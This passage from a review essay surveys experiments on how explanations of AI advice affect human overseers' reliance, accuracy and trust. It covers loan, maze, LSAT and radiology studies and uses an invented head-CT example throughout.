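A radiologist shown three similar scans might be misled in the same way. But the bird photographs had no species names, so they showed only that the AI had found something similar. Past scans with confirmed diagnoses would also give her evidence about the patient. If two of the three showed calcium deposits, for example, she would have a reason to doubt the flag. The experiment doesn't show whether labelled examples would do better.

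A study of loan decisions had similarly modest results. In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no AI, one had only the AI's advice, and the other four had the advice with one type of explanation each (examples, feature attributions, rules or counterfactuals). Accuracy did not differ significantly between any two groups. In a later exploratory analysis, people with counterfactual explanations followed correct advice more often, although they found these explanations harder to understand than feature attributions.

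The AI's stated confidence had a much clearer influence. When it was high, participants' odds of following the advice were about 3.4 times as great. Yet participants ranked the explanation as more important to their decisions than the AI's prediction, confidence or accuracy. People may not know which part of a screen influences them, which is another reason to be careful with interviews about what overseers need. Displayed figures can also mislead. The interface gave the AI's accuracy as 83%, its score on test data, but the AI judged only about 63% of the loans in the experiment correctly.

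### Following too often, or in the wrong cases

In many early experiments the AI was more accurate than the people it advised, so any explanation that made them more likely to follow its advice also made them more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by using an AI about as accurate as the participants. People with the AI's advice did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations brought no further improvement. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether or not it was correct.

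*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows why making people trust the AI less might achieve little. It separates two kinds of error. People can follow the AI too often or too seldom overall, or they can follow it about the right number of times but in the wrong cases.

Their method considers only cases where the person's first answer and the AI's advice differ, and compares four scores. *R* is the score of an ideal decision-maker who always makes the better choice given the available information. *R*₀ is the score from always following the AI or never following it, whichever is better. *R*ₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the participants did. *B* is what the participants actually scored. Then

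$$\text{reliance loss} = \frac{R - R_m}{R - R_0} \qquad\qquad \text{discrimination loss} = \frac{R_m - B}{R - R_0}$$

In the invented hospital test, the radiologists and the tool disagreed on 30 scans, and the tool was right about 20 of them. Given the advice alone, the radiologists followed it 18 times and ended up right 16 times. An ideal reader would have been right all 30 times, so *R* is 30, and always following the tool would have given 20 right answers. Someone who followed it 18 times and chose those scans perfectly would have been right 28 times. The reliance loss is therefore (30 − 28)/10, or 0.2, and the discrimination loss is (28 − 16)/10, or 1.2. The radiologists followed the tool almost as often as they should have, but they couldn't tell which 20 scans it was right about.

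Guo and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed the part of Bansal and colleagues' experiment that used questions from a law school admission test. Participants in every group followed the AI somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Nearly all the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions (discrimination loss), and explanations did not significantly reduce either kind of loss. The size of the discrimination loss is uncertain because the main estimate assumes an ideal reader who knows the answer to every question, but a more cautious estimate led to the same conclusion.

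They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling participants how accurate the AI was led to about the same reliance loss as showing them a heatmap, but a smaller discrimination loss. This fits Fok and Weld's observation that accuracy or confidence figures usually do as well as explanations. But the AI in this experiment was so much better than the participants that nobody could have gained much by overriding it.

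According to a footnote in the paper, an explanation computed from the case and the AI's answer gives an ideal decision-maker no new information, because that person already has both and knows how they relate to the truth. Such an explanation can help ordinary people only by making information they already have easier to use.

### When explanations make checking cheap

The strongest evidence in favour of explanations is based on how they save people effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people choose to over-rely on AI, though not always consciously. People weigh the effort of checking the AI against the risk of accepting a mistake, and follow it blindly when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

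A simplified calculation shows how this works. Suppose a right answer is worth *L* to someone and the advice is wrong with probability *p*. Blindly following the advice then costs *pL* on average. The alternatives are to do the task alone or to check the advice with the help of the explanation, each of which takes some effort. If the advice is wrong one time in five and a right answer is worth 10 units, blind following costs 2. Invented effort costs for a maze, in the same units, might be:

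| | Follow blindly | Solve alone | Check with explanation | Cheapest choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy maze, clear explanation | 2 | 1 | 1 | Solve or check |
| Hard maze, clear explanation | 2 | 5 | 1 | Check |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation | 2 | 5 | 4 | Follow blindly |
| The same, with *L* raised to 30 | 6 | 5 | 4 | Check |

The explanation made no difference on the easy maze because people would have solved it themselves anyway. On the hard maze, it led people who would otherwise have followed the AI blindly to check its answer, but only if the explanation was clear enough or the reward was high enough.

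Five experiments with 731 people supported this. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, they accepted wrong advice equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they accepted it less often when they had explanations, and this reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them more money. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to read or that came with harder mazes.

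Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that reading an AI's explanation of a comprehension question can take as much effort as answering the question. Earlier researchers had mostly tested explanations like these, which saved people no work, and this may explain many of the disappointing results elsewhere. Fok and Weld make a similar argument about verifiability, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also consider the reader's motives. A radiologist might find an explanation useful at ten in the morning but useless at the end of a night shift, when every check feels like more effort.

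The account also implies that overseers may be less likely to catch the remaining errors of a more accurate AI. If the tool improves until it is wrong one time in 50, the average loss from blindly following it on the hard maze falls from 2 to 0.2, and even an easy check no longer seems worthwhile. Raising the stakes for overseers, perhaps by auditing some of their decisions, might help, although the maze experiments tested only monetary stakes.

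As the earlier discussion of verifiability noted, a maze is an unusually favourable case. Casolin and colleagues point out that this line of research measured only overreliance and did not record people's answers before they saw the AI's advice. It therefore doesn't show whether the explanations also affected how often people followed correct advice. The experiments establish that explanations can reduce overreliance, but it is much less certain how many real tasks resemble a hard maze with a clearly marked path.

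### Making people think before they follow

Another approach, cognitive forcing, changes the procedure instead of the explanation. The interface is designed to make people think before they can accept the AI's advice, for example by making them wait, request the advice, or commit to their own answer first. In terms of the cost-benefit account, this makes blindly following the advice take more effort.

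Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). People using these designs accepted wrong advice less often than people who received only explanations. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, however, participants also followed correct advice less often, and they performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose between interfaces by surveying its radiologists could therefore reject the most effective one.

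The benefit was greater for people with a high "need for cognition", meaning that they enjoy effortful thinking. This kind of interface might therefore help least with the people most inclined to accept advice without thinking. But the trait may matter less on other tasks. It made no significant difference to accuracy in Cau and Spano's loan experiment, which did not use cognitive forcing.

More recent experiments give only indirect evidence about the method. Matschak and colleagues recommend that people record their own judgement before they see an explanation, but did not compare this with showing the explanation immediately. Cau and Spano cite several studies warning that gains from answering first may reflect greater agreement with the AI, including when it is wrong, which is also a problem with explanations.

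The standard design also complicates these results, because asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing. Casolin and colleagues' participants all chose a species before they saw the advice, and those who then saw examples still gave up more of their right answers. Matschak and colleagues' participants also answered first, yet switched to wrong answers more often than to right ones. In the used-car study, everyone had to look at each listing for at least 20 seconds, and the fuller display still made them more compliant. Answering first or waiting clearly didn't prevent overreliance in these experiments, but it may have limited it, so overreliance might be worse in ordinary work, where nobody asks for a first answer.

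In an older experiment that compared the two procedures directly, Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some people made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's prediction immediately. The researchers found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues question whether the two groups did equally well, because the best score each group could have achieved was different.

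Having the radiologist answer first would be awkward to arrange with the head CT tool. Even if the hospital hid the score and explanation until she had recorded her own reading, a scan's place at the top of the worklist might reveal that the tool had flagged it. To get an independent first reading, the hospital would have to mix some unflagged scans into the top of the list or give up part of the faster response to urgent cases that it probably bought the tool for.

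## Experiments on simplified causal and written explanations

The text the radiologist read at 02:21 reduced millions of numerical operations to one bright spot and two scores. Whoever designed it had to decide which factors to mention, how to state them, and who or what would write the sentences. Researchers have tested several of these choices, mostly on members of the public and students.

### How a score becomes a sentence

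Making a simplified causal explanation usually takes four steps:

1. **Score the factors.** *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes several methods. Software can mask one part of the input and measure how the output changes, calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes, or average a part's contribution over many combinations of parts.
2. **Choose a few.** Most explanations keep only the highest scores.
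3. **State them**, either as causes ("because of a bright spot") or as a counterfactual ("without that spot").
4. **Write the sentences.** Developers once used fixed templates for this and now often use a language model.

Each step can lose or distort something. Suppose the man moved during his scan and left a blurred streak beside the bright spot. An engineer edits out each feature in turn and reruns the tool:

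| | Streak present | Streak edited out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spot present | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| Spot edited out | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Removing the spot lowers the score by 0.65 when the streak is there and by 0.39 when it isn't, an average of 0.52. The same calculation for the streak gives 0.24. SHAP relies on averages of this kind. An explanation limited to one factor would name the spot, because it contributed more. But without the streak the score would have been 0.50, below the 0.60 threshold, so the tool would not have flagged the scan. The radiologist would want to know that, because a blurred image is a reason to doubt the flag.

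The third step adds an ambiguity. "Because of a bright spot" describes what raised the tool's score, but a hurried reader may take it as evidence that the man is bleeding. Like erasure tests, the counterfactual also depends on what the engineer replaces the spot with.

In the last step, a language model that receives "bright spot, 9 mm, contribution 0.52" might write "a dense 9 mm focus consistent with fresh blood". This sounds like an ordinary radiology report, but the language model has added a diagnosis that is not in the scores and is wrong in this case.

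### Why feature scores are not causes

Readers can also go wrong when every number is correct. The invented credit firm described earlier adds 0.02 points per euro of monthly income, deducts 45 for each late payment and 30 for each house move, and refused a customer who scored 606 because it requires 620. Suppose the average applicant scores 627. Feature attribution divides the difference of 21 points among the three inputs by comparing her with that average:

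| | Her value | Average | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | €1,800 | €3,000 | −24 |
| Late payments | 0 | 0.4 | +18 |
| House moves | 1 | 0.5 | −15 |

The "+18" beside late payments is positive because the applicant has never paid late, but someone reading it might conclude that paying late helps. A single late payment would lower her score by 45 points. Income has the largest negative contribution, yet she would need another €700 a month to be accepted, whereas one fewer house move would be enough. The contributions show how she differs from the average applicant. They don't show what would happen if something changed, or that moving house makes people worse at repaying debts.

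Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) observed similar mistakes in *Explanation Navigator*, when they interviewed nine participants about an AI model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. Each participant saw a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a curve showing how the score would change as one input varied. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation showed. When the researchers asked for something it did not show, participants often filled the gap with a plausible assumption without noticing. For example, some used features of the curve to judge how important an input was.

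Xuan and colleagues call these "leaky explanations" because they hide complexity that people must partly understand to interpret them correctly. Giving people more explanations, on a dashboard or through a chatbot, did not reliably correct their mistakes. So the researchers built a chatbot that first points out what the current explanation cannot show and why the reader's conclusion doesn't follow, then offers an explanation that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the new chatbot significantly improved their ability to recognise unsupported conclusions.

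The study tested whether people understood explanations but did not test whether they made better decisions with them. Still, it suggests an easy addition to the head CT tool, a line under the heatmap stating that the colours show what raised the score and do not distinguish blood from calcium.

### Length and new terms

If simplification can mislead, it needs to offer some benefit, most obviously saving time or improving comprehension. Two related studies from Harvard and Google measured both. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) recruited 600 people online for *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, and Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 for *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. Participants read if-then rules by which a supposed AI system chose meals or medicines for aliens. The researchers used aliens so that nobody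 could rely on prior knowledge. In the first study, participants checked whether a recommendation followed from the rules. In the second, they also predicted recommendations and worked out whether a change in the alien's situation would matter.

The researchers varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined terms and how often conditions repeated. A new term might be "windy", defined as "coughing or checking the news". In the 2019 study, extra terms slowed people by up to about 20 seconds per question and extra length by about ten, while repetition made little difference. People were also faster when the rules spelled out "coughing or checking the news" in a long line than when they defined a term for it, so splitting an explanation into labelled concepts can make it slower to use.

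Complexity had little effect on accuracy. There were a few small effects in 2018, but none of the variations made a significant difference in 2019. However, the researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed and had excluded people who failed the practice questions, leaving only 367 of the 900 in 2019. Careful people with enough time evidently cope with complexity by slowing down, but a radiologist with a queue of scans might make more errors instead.

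The time saved is also modest. If a shorter text saves ten seconds on each of the hospital's 186 monthly flags, the whole department saves 31 minutes a month. Because the rules in these experiments always matched the supposed system, neither study shows whether short explanations help people notice that an AI is wrong.

Brief explanations may help people learn. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) compared how well a language model's explanations and experts' brief ones taught people a problem-solving strategy. In an exploratory analysis, the experts' explanations helped people who started out stronger, while the language model's wordier ones were no better than learning without explanations. Language models used as judges had rated the wordier explanations highly, so a developer who relied on those ratings would have chosen the less useful text.

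### "Because" and "if"

*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) compared causal and counterfactual explanations. Its 127 participants used a simulated app that judged whether people were over the legal alcohol limit for driving, based on weight, sex, units drunk, drinking time and whether the stomach was full. For 40 cases, participants predicted the app's decision and then saw it. One group also read a cause ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), another read a counterfactual (with 3 units instead of 4, John would have been under the limit), and a third saw only the decision. Everyone then predicted the app's decisions for 40 new cases without help.

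| | Correct predictions, both stages | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

People given counterfactual explanations made slightly better predictions than people shown only the outcome. Those given causal explanations fell in between and did not differ significantly from either group. But people liked and trusted counterfactual explanations much more than causal ones, so the difference in ratings was exaggerated compared with the small and uncertain difference in what they had learned.

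The researchers suggest that a cause alone gives the reader no new information, since the number of units is already on the screen, whereas the counterfactual adds a second value that would have changed the result. Similarly, in the head CT text, "mainly because of a bright spot" directs the radiologist to the spot, and "without that spot, the score would have been 0.22" shows how much the flag depended on it.

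Predicting what an app will do is different from knowing when to follow it, and in Haag's pooled results counterfactual explanations did not measurably improve decisions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) found that counterfactuals with a single value did not significantly improve understanding or trust compared with no explanation, but counterfactuals with a range of values did. For the refused customer, "any income of at least €2,500" would be more informative than "an income of €2,500", because it shows that higher incomes would also be accepted.

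Software usually picks the counterfactual with the smallest change, which may not be the one people want. In a pilot study with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that the smallest change matched people's preference in only about 64% of cases. A numerically small change can be hard to make in practice. For example, the customer cannot undo a house move, however few points it involves.

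### Written reasons on two kinds of task

Language models can now write a fluent reason for almost any answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations with university students in technical subjects, using visual puzzles and verbal logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test.

In the first experiment, 27 students solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel of a pattern. They answered alone, again after seeing the AI's choice, and a third time after seeing an explanation, which was either text or a heatmap. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after students saw the AI's choice and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the AI's choice but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale when they saw the explanation.

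In the second experiment, 100 students in five groups each solved ten puzzles. One group worked alone. Each of the other four saw the AI's choice, either by itself or with one addition: a written explanation, a heatmap, or the probability that the AI gave to each possible answer. The AI was right on six puzzles and wrong on four. Cohen and colleagues measured how often students found the right answer when the AI was wrong, which they call error recovery. Students who saw written explanations recovered from 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw probabilities recovered from 37.5%.

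This difference was not statistically significant, so it is not strong evidence against written explanations. A test across all four AI groups gave *p* = 0.055, just above the usual limit of 0.05. Each group had only 20 students and each student saw four AI errors, so the percentages represent about 13 and 30 recoveries out of 80. The groups also used different AI models and different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older language model, supplied the answers and text for one group, while a specialised image model supplied the probabilities for the other. Students had to solve the puzzle as well as doubt the AI to recover, so slightly easier puzzles could have produced much of the gap. Overall accuracy was between 53.5% and 60.5% in the four AI groups, with no significant differences.

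On the LSAT questions, where 80 students had advice from ChatGPT-5, written explanations did best:

| Display | Followed right advice | Recovered from AI errors | Correct answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

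The AI was right on 60% of these questions, and only the students with its written explanations did better. They were significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on recovery is less certain because the paper reports identical test results for recovery and accuracy, which is probably a copying error. Even the best group left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

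Cohen and colleagues conclude that no single kind of support works everywhere and that designers should match it to the task. One possible reason for the contrast, consistent with cognitive fit theory, is that an LSAT argument consists of words, so a written explanation can point to the faulty step, whereas someone who reads about a visual pattern has to translate the words back into shapes. But the two tasks also differed in the AI model, the quality of its explanations and the probabilities it gave. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, which would have made them poor warnings.

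The prompts may also have mattered. The researchers asked the language model for the logic behind its best choice on the visual puzzles, but asked it to comment on every option for the LSAT questions. The LSAT explanations therefore gave readers alternatives to compare instead of a one-sided argument.

### Arguments for one side and for both

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested that difference in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They chose high school graduates as participants because this group knew enough science to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problems, which came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each participant judged eight answers from a language model, half of them wrong. Each group of 25 people saw different material beside the answers, such as a one-sided explanation, the model's long reasoning trace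 (the text it generates before answering), or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |

(The rates for wrong answers are implied by the paper's figures for precision and recall.) Only the arguments on both sides made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. An explanation for an overseer should do this, and the radiologist's text could easily include both sides too: "The density would fit fresh blood. The sharp edge and the lack of swelling would fit calcium."

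Palod and colleagues also conclude that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces persuade people without informing them. Their figures support this only partly. The explanations and traces both made people accept many more right answers but only slightly more wrong ones, so they must have carried some information. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so differences of five or six points could easily be chance, including the advantage of two-sided arguments in rejecting wrong answers.

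The used-car experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, which had more participants, supports the same conclusion. Written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but made no clear difference to how often they rejected wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that people had become better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

### Reading the explanation instead of the evidence

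An explanation can also affect whether people look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to review an AI system's verdicts on eight factual claims. All participants saw each verdict and how certain the system was, and could click to open the two documents behind the verdict. One group also saw a written explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or "do more research".

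Participants who received no written explanation were more likely to open all the evidence (83%, against 55% and 57% in the other two groups). Many people evidently treated the explanation as a substitute for at least one of the documents. This did no measurable harm, as the three groups used wrong verdicts at similar rates (32% to 39%) and right ones at similar rates (71% to 76%). Participants reported using the evidence more often than any other source.

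People who reported more trust in the system used its explanations more (a correlation of 0.26) and the evidence less (−0.29). These correlations are weak and cannot show whether reading evidence makes people more sceptical or sceptical people read more evidence. One participant described the second: "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". The correlation of 0.425 mentioned earlier comes from the same 208 people, because *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reprints this experiment.

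The paper also reports that people who trusted the AI more followed it more often overall, but less often within each of the three groups. Both results can hardly be true when the groups did not differ in trust, so the plus or minus signs on one set of figures are probably misprinted.

The layout may be the most useful part of the study. In earlier research that put the evidence behind external links, only 10% to 28% of people clicked. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, and nearly everyone read at least one. A radiologist already has the current scan in front of her, but the patient's earlier scans, which could show whether the spot is old, may be in another system. A button that opens them beside the flag might help her more than a longer explanation.

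### When the explanation is wrong

Most of these experiments used explanations that were at least sensible, but *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes two that used deliberately wrong ones. Morrison and colleagues asked people to identify birds with an AI's help and gave some of them explanations that did not match the picture. Accuracy fell, particularly among non-experts. Spitzer and colleagues ran a similar experiment with written explanations of architectural styles. Wrong explanations impaired people's performance both with the AI and later, when they worked alone.

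This later effect is worrying because a wrong explanation can do damage even when the advice is right. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026), in its review of earlier work, describes it as a "misinformation effect", in which people infer a faulty way of reasoning and keep it. For example, the head CT tool might correctly flag a bleed while a language model's text gives the spot's round shape as the reason. The patient gets the right treatment, but a trainee who reads fifty such texts may learn that round spots are blood. Neither the audit trail, where all fifty cases look like successes, nor the tool's accuracy figures would reveal the cause.

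A bad explanation can occasionally be useful, because readers may take it as a sign that the answer is bad too. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024), an experiment with 136 people, participants found explanations of wrong answers less helpful, lower in quality and more tiring to read than explanations of right ones. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants also spotted errors in the AI's logic by reading its explanations. The 2024 paper points out the danger of a good explanation for a wrong answer. Better writing removes the warning signs without correcting the answer, so a hospital that replaces clumsy template sentences with polished prose could make errors harder to notice.

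### Is fluent text worth the risk?

Written explanations make AI systems seem easier to understand. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people charts like those produced by SHAP and similar methods, with and without a language model's description. The descriptions raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People with the least experience of such charts gained most, so text could help someone who would otherwise ignore the chart. But the experiment did not measure whether people's understanding was correct or their decisions improved, and Xuan and colleagues' interviews show that people can easily misread an explanation they feel they understand.

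*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations, and that longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Avoiding this unwarranted confidence is a better reason to keep explanations short than saving a few seconds of reading. A radiologist who reads a short text directing her to the relevant spot still has to judge it herself, but a paragraph of radiological prose may give her the impression that the judgement has already been made.

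Fluent wording can convey doubt as well as confidence. In the 2024 study, people became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones when the explanations reflected how confident the model actually was. Warren and colleagues' explanations of uncertainty had no such clear effect, and some participants found them contradictory. The explanations described which passages in the evidence agreed or conflicted, but left readers to work out what that meant for the verdict. For the head CT tool, a plain sentence such as "the tool is often wrong about spots this small" would be easier to use, if the hospital has checked that it is true.

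## Trials with professionals and comparisons between kinds of reader

Most people in those experiments had little training in the task. A radiologist with years of training may notice that an explanation makes no sense where a student would accept it, or she may gain nothing from it because she can already read the scan. In several trials, doctors, nurses and ward managers did something close to their own work with an AI's help. A few other studies used different explanations written for different readers, which comes closer to testing whether each role needs its own format.

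### Annotated brain scans

The trial that most resembles the running example tested how well people detect bleeding on head CT scans. Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024), in *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, had 125 people each read the same 50 cases in three sessions, one without AI, one with the AI's verdict, and one with the verdict plus annotations on the scan. *The Lancet Digital Health* published the trial in 2026. According to Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, 50 of the readers were radiologists and 75 were other doctors or trainees, and the AI was right in 80% of cases.

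When the annotated advice was right, it multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 1.84 compared with no AI. A reader who is right on 80% of scans without AI would be right on about 88% with this advice. The improvement includes the benefit of the advice itself, so it does not show how much the annotations added.

The researchers also report that annotations reduced underreliance and improved performance, particularly on difficult scans that showed bleeding. The finding about underreliance must come from comparing annotated with plain advice, because people can only under-rely on advice they have received. It also fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification, since a marked bleed is easier to check than advice that a scan is clear.

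Underreliance caused more of the readers' errors than overreliance did, partly because the AI was right so often. With 40 right verdicts in 50 cases, a reader who rejects one in ten of the right verdicts gets four cases wrong. She would have to follow four of the ten wrong verdicts to make as many errors through overreliance.

Readers were 1.8 seconds faster per scan with correct annotated advice than without AI, but this difference could be due to chance. Readers, especially the novices, rated annotated advice as more useful than plain advice.

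### A biased model and a failing one

An older trial asked whether explanations protect clinicians from a model with a systematic fault. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians short case descriptions of patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Some of the advice came from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps on the chest X-rays. Alone, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time, and the advice changed this by the following number of percentage points:

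| | Advice alone | Advice with heatmap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11 points, and the heatmaps recovered about two of those, which could be chance. Some heatmaps highlighted features with no bearing on the diagnosis, such as low bone density, but most clinicians did not act on this clue. However, they saw only a handful of biased cases, so they had little opportunity to spot a pattern.

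Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone* cites a result like this as an example of what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for a system's failure that they had little power to prevent. The same could happen to the radiologist if scanner B's artefacts drive the scores. A heatmap that accurately highlighted the edge of the picture would give her a chance to notice the fault, and the hospital might then blame her if she missed it.

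A tool may also work well for months and then deteriorate. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, simulated this with heart sounds. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recordings as normal or abnormal. The AI was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers had told everyone it was 96% accurate in testing. Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they answered. The others answered first and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's verdict, a form of cognitive forcing.

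Accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. After the first block, participants did better than the AI but worse than the group that answered first had done unaided, so the failing AI was making their answers worse. Only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

There was no sign that answering before seeing the verdict had the benefit the researchers predicted. In the last block, where every verdict was wrong, the final answers of people who answered first were right on 52% of recordings, against 65% for those who saw the verdict first. Accuracy changed differently in the two groups over the four blocks (*p* = 0.037), but the gap in the last block is about 1.75 standard errors, too small to show that answering first does harm.

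The participants seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the group that first answered unaided, the accuracy of those answers held steady, but confidence in them fell faster than trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the 96% figure may have led people to question their own judgement. Earlier experiments found accuracy figures about as useful as explanations, but such figures go out of date. A help page that still gives the CT tool's original test results could make a radiologist less willing to reject the tool's errors.

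This trial varied the timing of the advice and did not test explanations of it. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra warning sign, so that block's results do not show the effect of wrong advice alone. Real deterioration is usually slower than the trial's fall from 90% to zero within 40 cases, and probably harder to notice. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, may be better placed to detect it than a doctor treating patients.

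### Modest gains, unevenly spread

Explanations improved specialists' decisions in some trials. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists had to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Their balanced accuracy, which gives melanomas and harmless moles equal weight, was 79.9% when they saw the AI's verdict alone and 82.7% when they also saw explanations. The effect, 0.29 standard deviations, is about three times the average in Haag's pooled experiments.

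But only 34 of the dermatologists improved, while 20 did worse and 22 stayed the same, so a hospital could not count on a given doctor benefiting. The explanations did not necessarily harm the 20 who did worse, since anyone's score varies a little between two sets of readings.

The group's earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists were more confident and more trusting when AI advice came with explanations than when it came without them, but they were not significantly more accurate.

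*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, by Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, also reports large individual differences. Ten sonographers estimated gestational age from ultrasound scans. Their average error was 23.5 days without AI, 15.7 with the AI's estimate and 14.3 when they also saw an explanation based on typical images. The last improvement could be due to chance. Some sonographers did worse with explanations, and nothing they had reported about themselves beforehand predicted who would. If this holds more widely, job and experience may be a poor basis for deciding which staff receive explanations.

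Language models can present their reasons in different formats. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these on radiologists. According to *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, a trade-press summary, step-by-step reasoning produced the best diagnoses and more appropriate reliance on the model. A list of possible diagnoses, which is a format doctors use all the time, made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions.

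This is awkward for designers who build what users request. Several participants in Lee and colleagues' interviews wanted to see the alternatives the system had considered, and a list of possible diagnoses seems an obvious way to show them. Perhaps a radiologist can check each step of an argument against the image, whereas a list only makes several answers seem plausible. A list that also gave the evidence against each diagnosis might do better and would be worth testing.

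### Looking at the reason instead of the roster

Outside diagnosis, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that suggests changes to nurses' shifts. Twelve ward managers and four nurses wore eye-tracking glasses while each accepted or declined six suggestions without explanations and six with short phrases as explanations, such as "reduction of overstaffing".

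| | Without explanations | With explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of viewing time on the suggestions (median) | 18.8% | 23.7% |
| Share of viewing time on the shift plan (median) | 71.2% | 63.5% |
| Suggestions accepted, out of six (mean) | 4.44 | 4.50 |
| Confidence, out of seven (mean) | 5.69 | 5.75 |

When people had explanations, they spent a smaller share of their time looking at the plan they were judging. Their decisions and confidence hardly changed, but in interviews most of those who had engaged with the explanations called them useful, and several said they were more willing to act on the advice. Rollwagen and colleagues take this to mean that the explanations reassured people and partly replaced their own checks. Warren and colleagues similarly found that readers with a written explanation opened fewer documents.

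The eye-tracking data may simply reflect that adding text to one part of a screen draws attention there, leaving a smaller share for everything else. Average time on the plan dropped from 124 to 104 seconds, but the researchers found no reliable change in absolute viewing times. They also did not score the suggestions as right or wrong, so it is unclear whether people checked too little or were just saved some work.

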